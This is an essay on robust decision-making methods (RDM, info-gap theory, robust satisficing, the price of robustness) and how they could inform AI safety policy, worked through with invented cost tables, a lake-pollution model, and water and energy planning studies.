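Lempert (2016) lists three qualities that such a box should have. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it, here 221 of 288, or 77 percent. Density is the share of futures inside it that are failures, here 88 percent. The third is that people can understand the box, which usually means it involves only a few inputs. Cutting the box further tends to raise density and lower coverage, so someone has to decide when to stop.

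The algorithm then sets those 250 futures aside and starts again on the rest. The second box contains 50 futures in which the harm is at least 60 and a new model arrives every month or two. The programme fails in 43 of these, although the tests catch at least 60 percent of the flaws in every one. Together, the two boxes account for 92 percent of the failures. Better tests would help in the first box, and more testers would help in the second because they could finish in two months instead of four.

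| Version of the programme | Failures in 1,000 futures |
|---|---|
| No programme | 600 |
| As first proposed | 288 |
| Tests take two months instead of four | 244 |
| Tests catch another 20 percent of all flaws (up to 100 percent) | 189 |
| Both changes | 137 |

If the changes cost about the same and an agency could afford only one, it would do better to improve the tests. It could decide this without knowing how often new models will arrive.

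The programme fails in 28.8 percent of these futures, but this would be its probability of failure only if every combination were equally likely. Choosing different ranges would change the percentage. The boxes are more useful because people can debate whether the conditions they describe, such as new models arriving every two months, are realistic. The model also leaves out any harm from models that developers use internally before release. More runs would not reveal this gap, because RDM can test a measure only in futures that the model can generate.

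A serious version would need more inputs, such as the length of the takeoff, how much AI research AI itself does, and whether foreign developers accept the same tests. Forecasts can help set the ranges for these inputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure a set of scenarios instead of optimizing around a single estimate. It also suggests agreeing in advance on signposts, which are observable events that will trigger a change of plan. For example, if AI came to do more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise the scenarios that assume slow progress.

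### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust strategies with the strategy with the best expected result and with a precautionary approach. They imagined a town beside a clear lake. The town gains from building, which adds phosphorus to the water, but if the concentration passes a threshold that nobody knows exactly, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may stay that way.

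ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilds the model in code. Each year the lake keeps 20 percent of its phosphorus, gains about 0.1 from natural sources and receives whatever the town adds. Above the threshold, recycled phosphorus adds another 0.25 a year. Each unit of pollution is worth 1 to the town, a cloudy lake costs it 10 a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent. The threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and evidence from nearby lakes suggests about 0.8.

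If the town fully trusts that evidence, its best strategy is to start by adding 0.31 a year and then raise the amount gradually. At the starting amount, the lake would settle at (0.1 + 0.31) / 0.8, or about 0.51. That is well below a threshold of 0.8, but if the threshold is really 0.3, the lake turns cloudy within a year or so and stays cloudy. Even if the town then stopped polluting altogether, the recycled phosphorus would hold the lake at about 0.44.

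A cautious strategy starts at 0.01, raises the amount by at most 0.01 a year and keeps about twice the safety margin. The exercise ran both strategies for 100 simulated years and compared their value to the town:

| True threshold | Trusting strategy | Cautious strategy | Regret of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −311 | −17 | 293 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose the town gives a weight of z to the case where the evidence is sound and 1 − z to the case where it is badly wrong. The trusting strategy has a weighted regret of (1 − z) × 293, and the cautious strategy has one of z × 8. The two are equal when z is about 0.97, so the town should choose the trusting strategy only if it is at least 97 percent sure that the evidence is sound.

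That figure is only a rough guide. ENGS 199.20 had to guess the cautious strategy's settings from a graph and could not fully reproduce the original results. The comparison also uses the two most extreme thresholds, and a town with intermediate strategies available would face a less stark choice. Still, the loss is 8 from a cautious mistake and 293 from a trusting one, and fairly large errors in the settings would leave most of that gap.

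Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of a robust strategy. Under the first, a robust strategy gives up some expected performance to be less sensitive to the assumptions. Under the second, it performs well enough across a wide range of futures, and under the third, it keeps options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. For the second definition, they counted a regret of up to 12 as good enough. In the classroom version, the cautious strategy never exceeds that limit, but the trusting strategy does whenever the threshold is below 0.6.

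They found that robust strategies may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different options. They also think robust methods keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults. For instance, the cautious strategy still allows the town to build, though slowly.

In the lake model, the town can measure the threshold accurately only when the lake is already close to it. Developers who hope to learn from experience how capable an AI model can safely become may have the same problem.

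### How wrong can the first guess be?

Info-gap theory doesn't need thousands of runs. Yakov Ben-Haim, one of the authors of the defence of satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, developed it for engineers and planners who have an estimate but don't know how far off it might be. The method starts from the estimate, ũ, and asks how large the error can get before a measure misses a set standard:

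α̂ = the largest α for which cost(u) ≤ limit at every u within a distance α of ũ

Here u is the true value of the uncertain input and α is the size of the error. The result, α̂, is the measure's robustness. Calculating it doesn't require the probability of any particular error.

The invented table of three measures gives a simple case. Let q be the chance that the danger is medium or high, and suppose that medium is three times as likely as high, as the worried expert thinks. The expected cost of minimal measures is then 0.75q × 30 + 0.25q × 100, or 47.5q. The same calculation gives 6 + 13q for the standing programme and 25 + 1.25q for the heavy restriction. The table gives the highest q at which each measure stays within a limit on expected cost:

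| Limit on expected cost | Minimal measures | Standing programme | Heavy restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | 8% | Never within the limit |
| 15 | 32% | 69% | Never within the limit |
| 30 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

If the first guess for q is 10 percent, as the relaxed expert thinks, and the limit is 15, the programme is more robust because it can tolerate an error of 59 percentage points, compared with 22 for minimal measures. With a limit of 7, minimal measures are more robust. They can still tolerate an error of about 5 points, but the programme's cost exceeds the limit even if the guess is exactly right. The order changes at a limit of about 8.3, so a finance ministry and a safety agency with limits on either side of that figure could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which measure is more robust.

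A stricter standard leaves less room for error, or at best the same amount. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* plots this trade-off for tuberculosis, using a ceiling on how common the disease may be after ten years as the standard. As health officials lower the ceiling, their policy can tolerate only smaller errors in the epidemiological model.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has long objected that info-gap theory searches only around the first guess. He argues that under severe uncertainty the guess may be wildly wrong, so we can learn little about how a measure performs near the truth from how it performs near the guess. He also regards the method as the worst-case rule applied to a small neighbourhood. Ben-Haim replies that α has no upper limit, so the analysis allows for errors of any size. He adds that the worst-case rule requires people to know the worst case,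 while info-gap theory does not.

The reply is correct about α, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the search stops at the first failure. Suppose the first guess is that the most dangerous period of AI development will last 24 months. One measure fails only if the period lasts between 18 and 20 months, and another fails whenever it lasts less than 15. The first can tolerate an error of only 4 months and the second an error of 9, so by info-gap theory's standard the second is more robust. Yet if the period lasted three months, the first would work and the second would be useless. Testing both measures against many futures would show this.

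None of this affects the table above, because expected cost there rises steadily with q. A measure that fails at one value also fails at every higher one, so the first guess can't change which measure tolerates the highest q. Info-gap theory is probably safe to use when a higher value of the uncertain input is always worse. Where a measure can fail in the middle of the range and work again further out, analysts should test the whole range.

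### Which measure counts as the most robust?

Each of the three invented measures is the most robust by a different criterion. Minimal measures keep the expected cost below 7 over the widest range of q, the programme has the smallest maximum regret, and the restriction has the least bad worst case. An official who calls a measure "robust" therefore tells the public very little unless they also say which criterion they used.

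Real planning problems produce the same kind of disagreement. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016) showed that different robustness criteria can rank the same strategies differently. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) used a model of the climate and the economy to compare choosing the best expected result with two other criteria that give more weight to the worst cases. Those two criteria favoured spending more on near-term emissions cuts.

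A more recent climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), evaluates policies under 100 structurally different versions of a model. It compares policies mainly by their largest regret across the versions, and alternatively by their average regret. As its title indicates, accounting for model uncertainty favours faster emissions cuts.

Choosing the measure with the lowest average regret is the same as using the equal-probability rule, although it sounds like a milder form of minimax regret. To calculate regret, analysts subtract the lowest cost in each future, which is the same whichever measure people choose. The measure with the lowest average regret is therefore always the one with the lowest average cost. An analyst who adds ten more versions of a pessimistic model can thus change the result, just as splitting one future into four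 did in the invented table.

Lempert and Collins's three definitions led to the same conclusion about the lake, so the choice of yardstick doesn't always matter. Analysts can easily check whether it matters in their own case, because most of the work is in running the model, and once they have the results they can apply five yardsticks almost as easily as one.

### How far have these methods reached AI?

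In 2023, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum described how researchers could apply these methods to AI governance. It proposed a simulation in which companies, regulators and members of the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. An algorithm would then search for good combinations of measures and test them in tens of thousands of futures. The series outlined two applications, fairness and existential risk, but its author called the outlines very rough and did not build a model.

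Three years later, *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026) proposed a shared open-source model for think tanks, perhaps with a consultancy to adapt it to each one. Drescher still knew of nobody doing such work. He illustrates the need with a possible Chinese move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The move could be a blockade or an invasion, the chip factories might or might not survive, and the United States might or might not have built its own. There are soon more combinations like these than a planning workshop can discuss.

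Drescher also sees some dangers. Think tanks that all relied on one model would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas their separate plans now fail in different ways. AI companies could also use an open model to predict what the think tanks will do. Drescher thinks the benefits outweigh the first danger. That danger also seems smaller than the danger of having no model, as long as users change the assumptions and don't just copy the results.

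Mengesha, who found that developers neglect preparation for accidents, presents RDM as an alternative to forecast-based planning. He argues that under deep uncertainty, planning around a forecast leads either to deadlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence. His paper on coordination proposes a registry, run by a public authority, that would publish a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for each one, and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Officials could then look for gaps between the plans before a crisis. The paper doesn't run any scenarios.

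The nearest thing to an application is a pilot from August 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, in which Mengesha, Collins and colleagues asked what governments would need to be able to do in an AI emergency. They point to Britain, where influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but pandemic preparations did not anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms.

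The team collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To get variety, they defined three yes-or-no features for each group, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with every combination. They also listed 65 government capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would apply, whether a government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then scored the capability's effectiveness and side effects on a three-point scale.

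Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every decision rule tested. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model came first with 32 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that lacked any of those 12 could fail.

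If the first result held up, governments could start on coordination without first deciding how much risk to accept. But the evidence for it is thin, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, no more than twice each, and they did the rating themselves. They also gave the scenarios no explicit weights, so a type of threat counts for more when more scenarios involve it. They cite a cautionary example from the United States, where 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, and the list also leaned toward terrorism.

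*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) starts from assessments by experts and ordinary people, then uses generative AI to add a policy to written scenarios and evaluate the new versions. This can cover far more cases than a panel could read. However, the result depends on how a language model evaluates a story, rather than on stated relations that a critic could change and run again.

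A limited search found no completed quantitative study that takes an AI safety measure through the full RDM process, with a computer model, many futures and a search for failure conditions. The harder part is specifying the model's relations, not finding computing power, since the testing example above needs only a spreadsheet. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic data. A model of AI risk has no comparable record of catastrophes and safety spending to match, so its builders would have to keep a much wider range of futures, including some in which the measure does nothing.

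## Is there good reason to prefer robustness to the best expected result?

Testing measures against thousands of futures shows where each one fails, but somebody still has to choose between them. Lempert and the other developers of RDM usually leave the final choice to officials, and recommend a rule for making it called robust satisficing, which is to choose the measure that does well enough across the widest range of futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether this is a better rule than choosing the measure with the best expected result.

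The case for robustness starts from the danger of relying on a best guess, since the measure that looks best under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly object that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule evaluates measures by the most pessimistic probabilities and ignores the moderate ones. Robust satisficing considers the whole range of probabilities and favours measures that give acceptable results across more of it.

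### Versions of the rule

In symbols, the robustness of a measure a is

robustness(a) = μ({s : cost(a, s) ≤ limit})

Here s is a future, and μ is the size of a collection of futures, most simply its share of the full list. In another version, s is a set of probabilities, and the safety measure passes if its expected cost under those probabilities is within the limit. Analysts who use RDM usually set the limit on regret instead of cost.

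Robust satisficing developed from the domain criterion, a rule Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Starr's rule is to choose the measure that is best, not just good enough, under the largest share of probability sets. The table below applies both rules to the three invented measures, giving equal weight to every possible set of probabilities for low, medium and high danger.

| Measure | Has the lowest expected cost | Expected cost of 15 or less | Expected cost of 30 or less |
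|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal measures | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| Standing programme | 83% | 34% | 89% |
| Heavy restriction | 15% | 0% | 100% |

The programme ranks first under both Starr's rule and robust satisficing with a limit of 15. If the limit is 30, the restriction meets it under every set of probabilities, although it is the cheapest measure under only 15 percent of the sets.

### Do the counts hide probabilities?

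Mogensen and Thorstad first object that such percentages may bring back the probabilities that the method is meant to avoid. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of all acceptable long-run outcomes that it leaves within reach. They acknowledged that this is equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and scoring acceptable ones 1 and the rest 0.

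The result therefore depends on how analysts divide up the future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes four plausible paths to 2030, in which AI progress plateaus, slows, stays steady or accelerates dramatically. Suppose a research programme does well enough if progress plateaus or slows, and an emergency plan does well enough if it stays steady or accelerates. They tie, with two futures each. An analyst then splits acceleration into two futures, because it could begin in the United States or in China. The emergency plan now does well enough in three futures out of five and ranks first. The split has raised the weight on acceleration from 25 to 40 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

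The invented testing programme, with its 1,000 futures, has the same problem. An agency can't choose between better and faster tests without knowing how often new models will arrive, even though better tests left fewer failures overall (189, against 244 for faster tests). In the 200 futures where a new model arrives every month or two, faster tests left 68 failures and better tests left 93. If the agency thinks such short intervals have more than about a 44 percent chance, and treats the futures as otherwise equally likely, it should choose faster tests.

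An objection from Leonard Savage applies to counting sets of probabilities instead of futures. An official who thinks the worried and relaxed experts are equally likely to be right has to average their figures for high danger, 10 percent and 2 percent. That gives the official a single probability, 6 percent, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply based on some philosophers' view that incomplete evidence calls for an equally incomplete opinion. On this view, a range of probability sets represents that opinion better than any single set. If no set in the range is correct, the weights can't be the chances of each set being correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how persuasive this is, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct set to discover. The reply also fails for counts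 of futures, because exactly one future will happen.

Schwartz and colleagues think we can judge robustness without probabilities. Their example is a student who wants to study field biology and is choosing between Brown, which has three suitable professors, and Swarthmore, which has one. Brown is the more robust choice because more professors can leave before the student has nobody to study with. But this assumes that Brown's professors aren't much more likely to leave than Swarthmore's. If all three were about to retire, Swarthmore would be the safer choice.

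Probabilities are sometimes unnecessary. Let q again be the chance that the danger is medium or high. If the limit on expected cost is 15, minimal measures meet it as long as q is no more than 32 percent, and the programme meets it up to 69 percent. The programme therefore meets the limit wherever minimal measures do, so it is at least as likely to meet it, whatever anyone believes about q. Ben-Haim's lecture notes, *Paradox of Choice* (2018), describe robust satisficing as a proxy for the probability of survival. The proxy is safe when one measure meets the limit in every future where the other does, and in some others too. When each meets it in futures where the other fails, somebody has to decide how much those futures matter.

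### Why settle for "good enough"?

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is that satisficing needs its own defence, because Starr's rule takes account of robustness without any standard of "good enough". Schwartz and colleagues answer with the example of someone who needs $1 million to retire. That person should look for the investment plan that reaches $1 million under the widest range of conditions, which may be very different from the plan with the highest expected return.

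Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s, recommended it because people can't do all the calculations needed to find the best option. Schwartz and colleagues think that even someone with unlimited ability to calculate should satisfice if the information needed to estimate probabilities well doesn't exist. They also distinguish satisficing from the worst-case rule. The student who chooses Brown wants an education that is good enough in many different circumstances, not protection against the worst circumstances, which may be impossible to identify.

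Their argument is most convincing where there is a natural line, such as the one between human survival and extinction. A limit of 15 or 30 on the cost of a testing programme is more likely to come from a budget negotiation. A pass-or-fail limit also doesn't reflect how badly a measure fails. If the limit is 35 and the danger is high, the programme totals 40 and minimal measures total 100, but the rule counts each as one failure. An agency could reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for the very worst outcomes.

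Mogensen and Thorstad offer a different defence, based on voting. They treat each set of probabilities as a voter, and futures can be voters too. Starr's rule then works like an election in which each voter chooses one candidate. Suppose 60 percent of voters want a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent want taxes alone. The mixture wins, but if a second mixture with a slightly larger subsidy is added, the 60 percent may split evenly between the two, and taxes alone win with 40 percent.

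Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most people who accept one mixture would also accept the other, so the extra option does little harm. This matters for policy because analysts can divide almost any measure into versions. They could list a year-long pause in AI development as pauses of 11, 12 and 13 months, which might take votes from one another under Starr's rule.

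The defence requires a fixed limit, but if the limit is on regret, a new option can change which of the old ones pass. With a regret limit of 30, the programme and the restriction both pass in all three futures of the invented table. Adding the giant state laboratory that nobody wants raises the programme's regret in the high-danger future to 40, so only the restriction still passes in all three. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because officials don't want their choices to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though every option would then have zero regret.

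Approval voting may not be the best system, however. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that voting methods with no standard of "good enough" might do as well, and they consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing. One such method compares the options two at a time. In the invented table, the programme is cheaper than minimal measures in two of the three futures, and cheaper than the restriction in two, so it wins without anyone setting a limit.

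Other rules optimize but allow for error in the probabilities. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares a rule that treats estimated probabilities as exact with more cautious versions, across the whole range of probabilities that might be true. The rule that treats estimates as exact did better in part of that range. The best worst-case performance came from a caution setting of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so beyond some point extra caution did not improve the worst case.

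*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) applies a similar idea to the eradication of an invasive species, using ranges for both the probabilities and the values of the outcomes. These ranges were enough to rule out three options and support the decision officials had made. So officials can guard against bad estimates and still look for the best option.

### A procedure for institutions

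Perhaps robust satisficing doesn't have to define the right choice. Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, regards RDM and similar methods as heuristics, meaning practical procedures that often lead to good decisions. For example, planners wanted the flood wall along the Thames in London to last until 2100, but climate models couldn't reliably predict local water levels that far ahead.

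The full paper, *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* (2025), uses this idea to answer the question of why institutions don't simply maximize expected value. Even if the right act is always the one with the best expected result, calculating expected results may be a poor way to find it. Someone who made every family decision by calculation would probably have a colder family than someone who acted out of love. For an institution, a full probability model may cost more than it can afford, and consultants may refuse to build one they wouldn't trust. A complicated model can also fit sparse data so closely that it predicts worse than a simple one.

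Thorstad thinks these methods suit institutions better than individuals because institutions can pay for computer models, make decisions in groups, and have to explain those decisions to others. This seems a better defence of RDM than the claim that it avoids probabilities. But whether these methods work is a factual question, and Mogensen and Thorstad note that nobody can yet observe the long-run results of policies chosen this way. Existing studies mostly cover how officials use the tools and what they think of them.

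### The case for rough probabilities

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, advises people to stick to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". This advice is stronger than it looks, because a careful expected-value calculation averages over the ways a best guess could be wrong instead of relying on that guess alone.

In the invented table, the programme has a lower expected cost than minimal measures once q is above about 17 percent. An official who goes by a best guess of 10 percent would choose minimal measures. But if the official also sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 60 percent, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 20 percent, and the programme has the lower expected cost, at 8.6 against 9.5. The official has then allowed for a serious mistake without any special rule for robustness. Similarly, in the lake model, the trusting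 strategy had the better expected result only once the town was about 97 percent sure of its evidence.

Rough probabilities are often good enough, too. An official who is sure that q is between 25 and 70 percent doesn't need to narrow it down, because the programme is cheapest throughout that range. Someone who counts futures without stating probabilities still gives each future a weight, and other people can criticize that weight only if they know what it is.

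Schwartz and colleagues would object to the one-in-five chance. People pressed for a number can produce one, but it may mean nothing, and inventing probabilities can lead to bad decisions. The example gives this objection some support. If the official had said one in ten, the average would have been 15 percent and minimal measures would have been cheaper, yet few people could honestly say which figure is right.

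*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position. A single probability of extinction can be informative if it comes with a clear time horizon, a definition of the outcome and the assumptions behind it. Without these, two precise estimates can seem comparable when they are about different things. Even when nobody can estimate the probability well, researchers can study which assumptions matter and which measures work across plausible conditions. In the invented case, the switching point of 17 percent and the evidence on either side of it would be the most useful information for a minister. Supporters of both approaches could accept that, and it commits the minister to less than "the risk is 20 percent" or "the programme is robust".

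### What if nobody can weigh the long-run effects?

Both approaches assume that people can say something useful about the consequences of a measure. When they can't, philosophers call the situation "cluelessness." Safety research might lead to trustworthy AI that benefits people for centuries. It might also make powerful AI easier to build and sell, and so bring a catastrophe closer. These distant effects could be much larger than any cost or benefit in a ten-year budget.

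Under the worried expert's probabilities, the programme's expected cost is 7.8 lower than that of minimal measures. Suppose some reasonable people expect its distant effects to lower the cost by a further 10, while others expect them to raise it by 10. The programme is then better on some reasonable views and worse on others. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* considers a rule that permits any option unless another is better under every reasonable set of probabilities. This rule permits both the programme and minimal measures. The paper concludes that no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities of effective altruism while taking the long-term view and reflecting the depth of the uncertainty.

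The natural reply is that unknown effects cancel out, because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online essay, defends judging ordinary acts, such as saving a child's life, by their expected value. It sets aside deliberate attempts to prevent human extinction, which are the hard cases for AI policy. People have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects from such attempts, and no obvious way to compare them. If the reasons balanced exactly, making a programme one dollar cheaper should be enough to decide in its favour, and many people find that hard to believe.

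Robust satisficing doesn't solve the problem of unpredictable distant effects. Analysts can test a measure only against effects in their model, and if they added large enough distant effects, both good and bad, every measure would fail in many futures. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, try to address this by distinguishing between choosing the right act and deciding in a reasonable way. That distinction may reassure a conscientious official, but it doesn't show which measure is better for people living in 2500.

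The problem is much smaller for a government that gives weight mainly to people alive now, or that discounts future losses at the usual rates. At 3 percent a year, a loss of 100 two centuries from now counts as about 0.3 today. Someone who rejects discounting for ethical reasons can't dismiss distant effects so easily.

### When the disagreement changes the choice

Robust satisficing selects the same measure whether it defines the right choice or is only a useful procedure. Satisficing and optimizing also often select the same measure. With the worried expert's probabilities, for example, the programme has the lowest expected cost, and it also comes first under Starr's rule and under robust satisficing with a limit of 15.

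These disputes matter least for cheap measures. For example, the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package is worth its cost even if it lowers the risk only very slightly. A person who distrusts every published risk estimate and a person who averages them all could both support it, provided they think the work does some good and don't give much weight to its unknown effects centuries from now.

A long pause in AI development is harder to agree on, because society would lose a great deal by pausing in the futures where the danger is low. Whether a pause is better than the alternatives can depend on how much weight officials give those futures, where they set the limit, and how far ahead they look. An official who recommends a pause because it "works in most futures" has already judged how much each future counts, and should publish that judgement with the recommendation.

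## Is the most robust measure also the cheapest over time?

Officials would find a costly measure, such as a pause, much easier to defend if it saved money in the end. Engineers often say that high sea walls and spare water supplies save money because, although they cost more to build, they prevent damage that would cost even more. Whether the same is true of AI safety measures depends partly on what "cheapest" means, because each of the three invented measures is the cheapest in some sense.

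### Three meanings of "cheapest"

A finance ministry with a tight budget may want the lowest outlay now. Minimal measures cost 0 upfront, compared with 6 for the standing programme and 25 for the heavy restriction. An auditor thirty years later would ask which measure had the lowest total cost in the future that occurred. That would be minimal measures if the danger was low, the programme if it was medium, and the restriction if it was high. Nobody can know the level of danger in advance, so people choosing today can only aim for the lowest expected total cost.

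The programme is the most robust of the three measures under minimax regret, because its largest regret, 10, is the smallest. But it is never the cheapest to start, and it turns out cheapest in only one of the three futures. Anyone who calls it the cheapest over time must therefore mean that it has the lowest expected cost, which depends on how likely the danger is.

Suppose again that medium danger is three times as likely as high danger, and let q be the chance of either. Choosing the programme over minimal measures costs 6 now. It saves nothing later if the danger is low, 30 − 6 = 24 if it is medium, and 100 − 34 = 66 if it is high. The average saving when the danger is medium or high is 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 66 = 34.5, so the programme is cheaper on average when

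34.5q > 6, or q > 6 / 34.5 ≈ 0.174

This break-even point of about 17 percent falls between the relaxed expert's estimate of q, 10 percent, and the worried expert's, 40 percent. The break-even point also depends on how severe the danger is likely to be. It would be 25 percent if every dangerous future were of the medium kind and 9 percent if every one were of the high kind.

The restriction is the most robust measure by the worst-case rule, but with the same 3 to 1 ratio it never has the lowest expected cost. It costs 19 more than the programme now and saves only 11.75 more later on average, even if q is 100 percent. It would have the lowest expected cost only if the chance of high danger were at least 57 percent with medium danger as the only alternative, or at least 66 percent with low danger as the only alternative.

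### The price of robustness

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim examined how much people give up when they protect a plan against errors in its inputs. An older method assumed that every uncertain input would take its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose how many inputs could go wrong together. For a plan that has to stay within a limit b, such as a budget, their condition is

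Σ aⱼxⱼ + max over S of Σ dⱼxⱼ (for j in S) ≤ b, where S has at most Γ members

Here xⱼ is the amount of item j in the plan, aⱼ is the estimated amount of the budget each unit needs, and dⱼ is the most that a unit's need could exceed that estimate. S is the set of items that need more than estimated, and the formula uses the most damaging set of up to Γ items. The planner trusts every estimate if Γ is 0, while a plan made with Γ equal to the number of items stays within the limit even if every item needs the most it could.

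Suppose an AI testing agency signs five contracts for 10 each, and each could overrun by 4. Covering every overrun requires a reserve of 20. Setting Γ to 2 covers any two overruns and requires a reserve of only 8. If each contract has a 10 percent chance of overrunning, independently of the others, more than two will overrun less than 1 percent of the time, so the agency would rarely need the other 12.

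Bertsimas and Sim found a similar pattern when they chose among 200 items of uncertain weight to maximize a load's value under a weight limit. Complete protection against overloading reduced the load's value by 5.5 percent. Accepting up to about a 0.6 percent chance of overloading reduced it by only 1.5 percent.

This bargain depends on errors being independent. If all five of the agency's contracts rely on the same scarce chips, a shortage could make them all overrun together. With a 10 percent chance of a shortage, the reserve of 8 would then be too small 10 percent of the time. AI dangers may well be similarly linked, since many companies build their products on the same few models.

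The three invented measures have a similar pattern of costs. For the relaxed expert, moving from minimal measures to the programme adds 2.8 to the expected cost and cuts the worst total from 100 to 40. Moving from the programme to the restriction adds another 17.9 and cuts the worst total by only 10 more. The worried expert expects the programme to cost 7.8 less than minimal measures, and the restriction to cost 14.3 more than the programme. The two experts therefore disagree about whether the programme lowers the expected cost, but both expect the restriction to cost much more than the programme.

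### Lima's water plan

Lima, one of the largest desert cities in the world, gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects (reservoirs, tunnels, treatment works and desalination plants) at a total cost of $2.7 billion. It had based its plans on recent trends in demand and on the past climate. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) tested the projects in 300 futures that combined different levels of demand and river flow in 2040. It counted the supply as reliable if it met at least 90 percent of demand 90 percent of the time.

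For each of three budgets, they searched for the set of projects that would keep the supply reliable in the most futures. The table shows the results if SEDAPAL could build any of the projects:

| Projects | Cost | Where the supply is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Six | $1.24 billion | Demand is near the forecast and rivers flow as in the past, or conditions are easier |
| Ten | $1.83 billion | The same futures, plus a few with higher demand or less river flow |
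| Twelve | $2.48 billion | No additional futures |

The ten-project plan costs about a quarter less than the twelve-project plan, and its supply is no less reliable. The two extra projects would both serve northern Lima, where three others could meet all the demand more cheaply. The analysts also left out a project to build a reservoir and treatment works, which would reduce the city's supply in dry futures by drawing on the same river as a more effective plant.

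So the study saved money by finding projects that added nothing to robustness. The ten-project plan, which protects against harder conditions, still costs $590 million more than the six projects that would be enough if the forecasts came true. Kalra and colleagues do not estimate the cost of the shortages that the extra spending would prevent, so their results can't show which plan has the lowest expected total cost.

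They call three projects, costing $794 million together, "no-regret" because all the efficient plans include them. The term is slightly too strong, because the existing system would just meet the standard without them if demand stayed at its current level and the rivers kept flowing as before. SEDAPAL would also need to add other projects as conditions changed. In many of the 300 futures, even building every project on the list would not be enough, and the city would have to use less water or find new sources.

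### Southern California's water plan

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) is closer to a case where the robust choice is also the cheap one. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies a fast-growing region of Southern California, planned to use more groundwater and recycle over six times as much wastewater. Researchers tested its plan in 200 futures, all with less rain and snow than in the past. They calculated the present value of supply and shortage costs over 35 years for each future. They priced a shortage at about 2.5 times the current cost of imported water, because the agency would probably have to buy more imported water in a drought.

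The researchers treated a total cost above $3.75 billion as unacceptable. The agency's existing plan exceeded that in nearly 120 futures. In one of them, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages another $1.9 billion. The worst results came when local rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imports heavily, and less water seeped into the ground.

The agency could reduce these losses by storing more water for dry years, capturing storm water, recycling sooner and helping customers use less. If it took all of these steps at once, almost none of the 200 futures exceeded the limit. If it kept the existing plan but added measures when its reserves ran low, about 30 did.

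Acting early also saved money on ordinary supplies, as well as on shortages, because the agency expected local water and efficiency measures to cost less than imports. The result therefore depends on a price forecast. If imports were cheap, early action would be more like insurance. RAND also notes that acting quickly could take a lot of staff time and political goodwill, which the totals leave out. Every future in the test was dry, so the counts don't show how often the extra measures would be unnecessary.

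### Power stations in northern Europe and Britain

Robustness cost slightly more in a study of electricity in northern Europe. *Modeling Robust Energy Systems Considering Weather Uncertainty and Nuclear Power Failures* (2025) looks for the cheapest mix of power stations when the weather is uncertain and nuclear plants may stop without warning. It puts the price of robustness at 0.6 percent of the system's cost. The resulting system has few or no power shortages, even with a lot of nuclear power and in combinations of bad weather and breakdowns more extreme than those used to design it.

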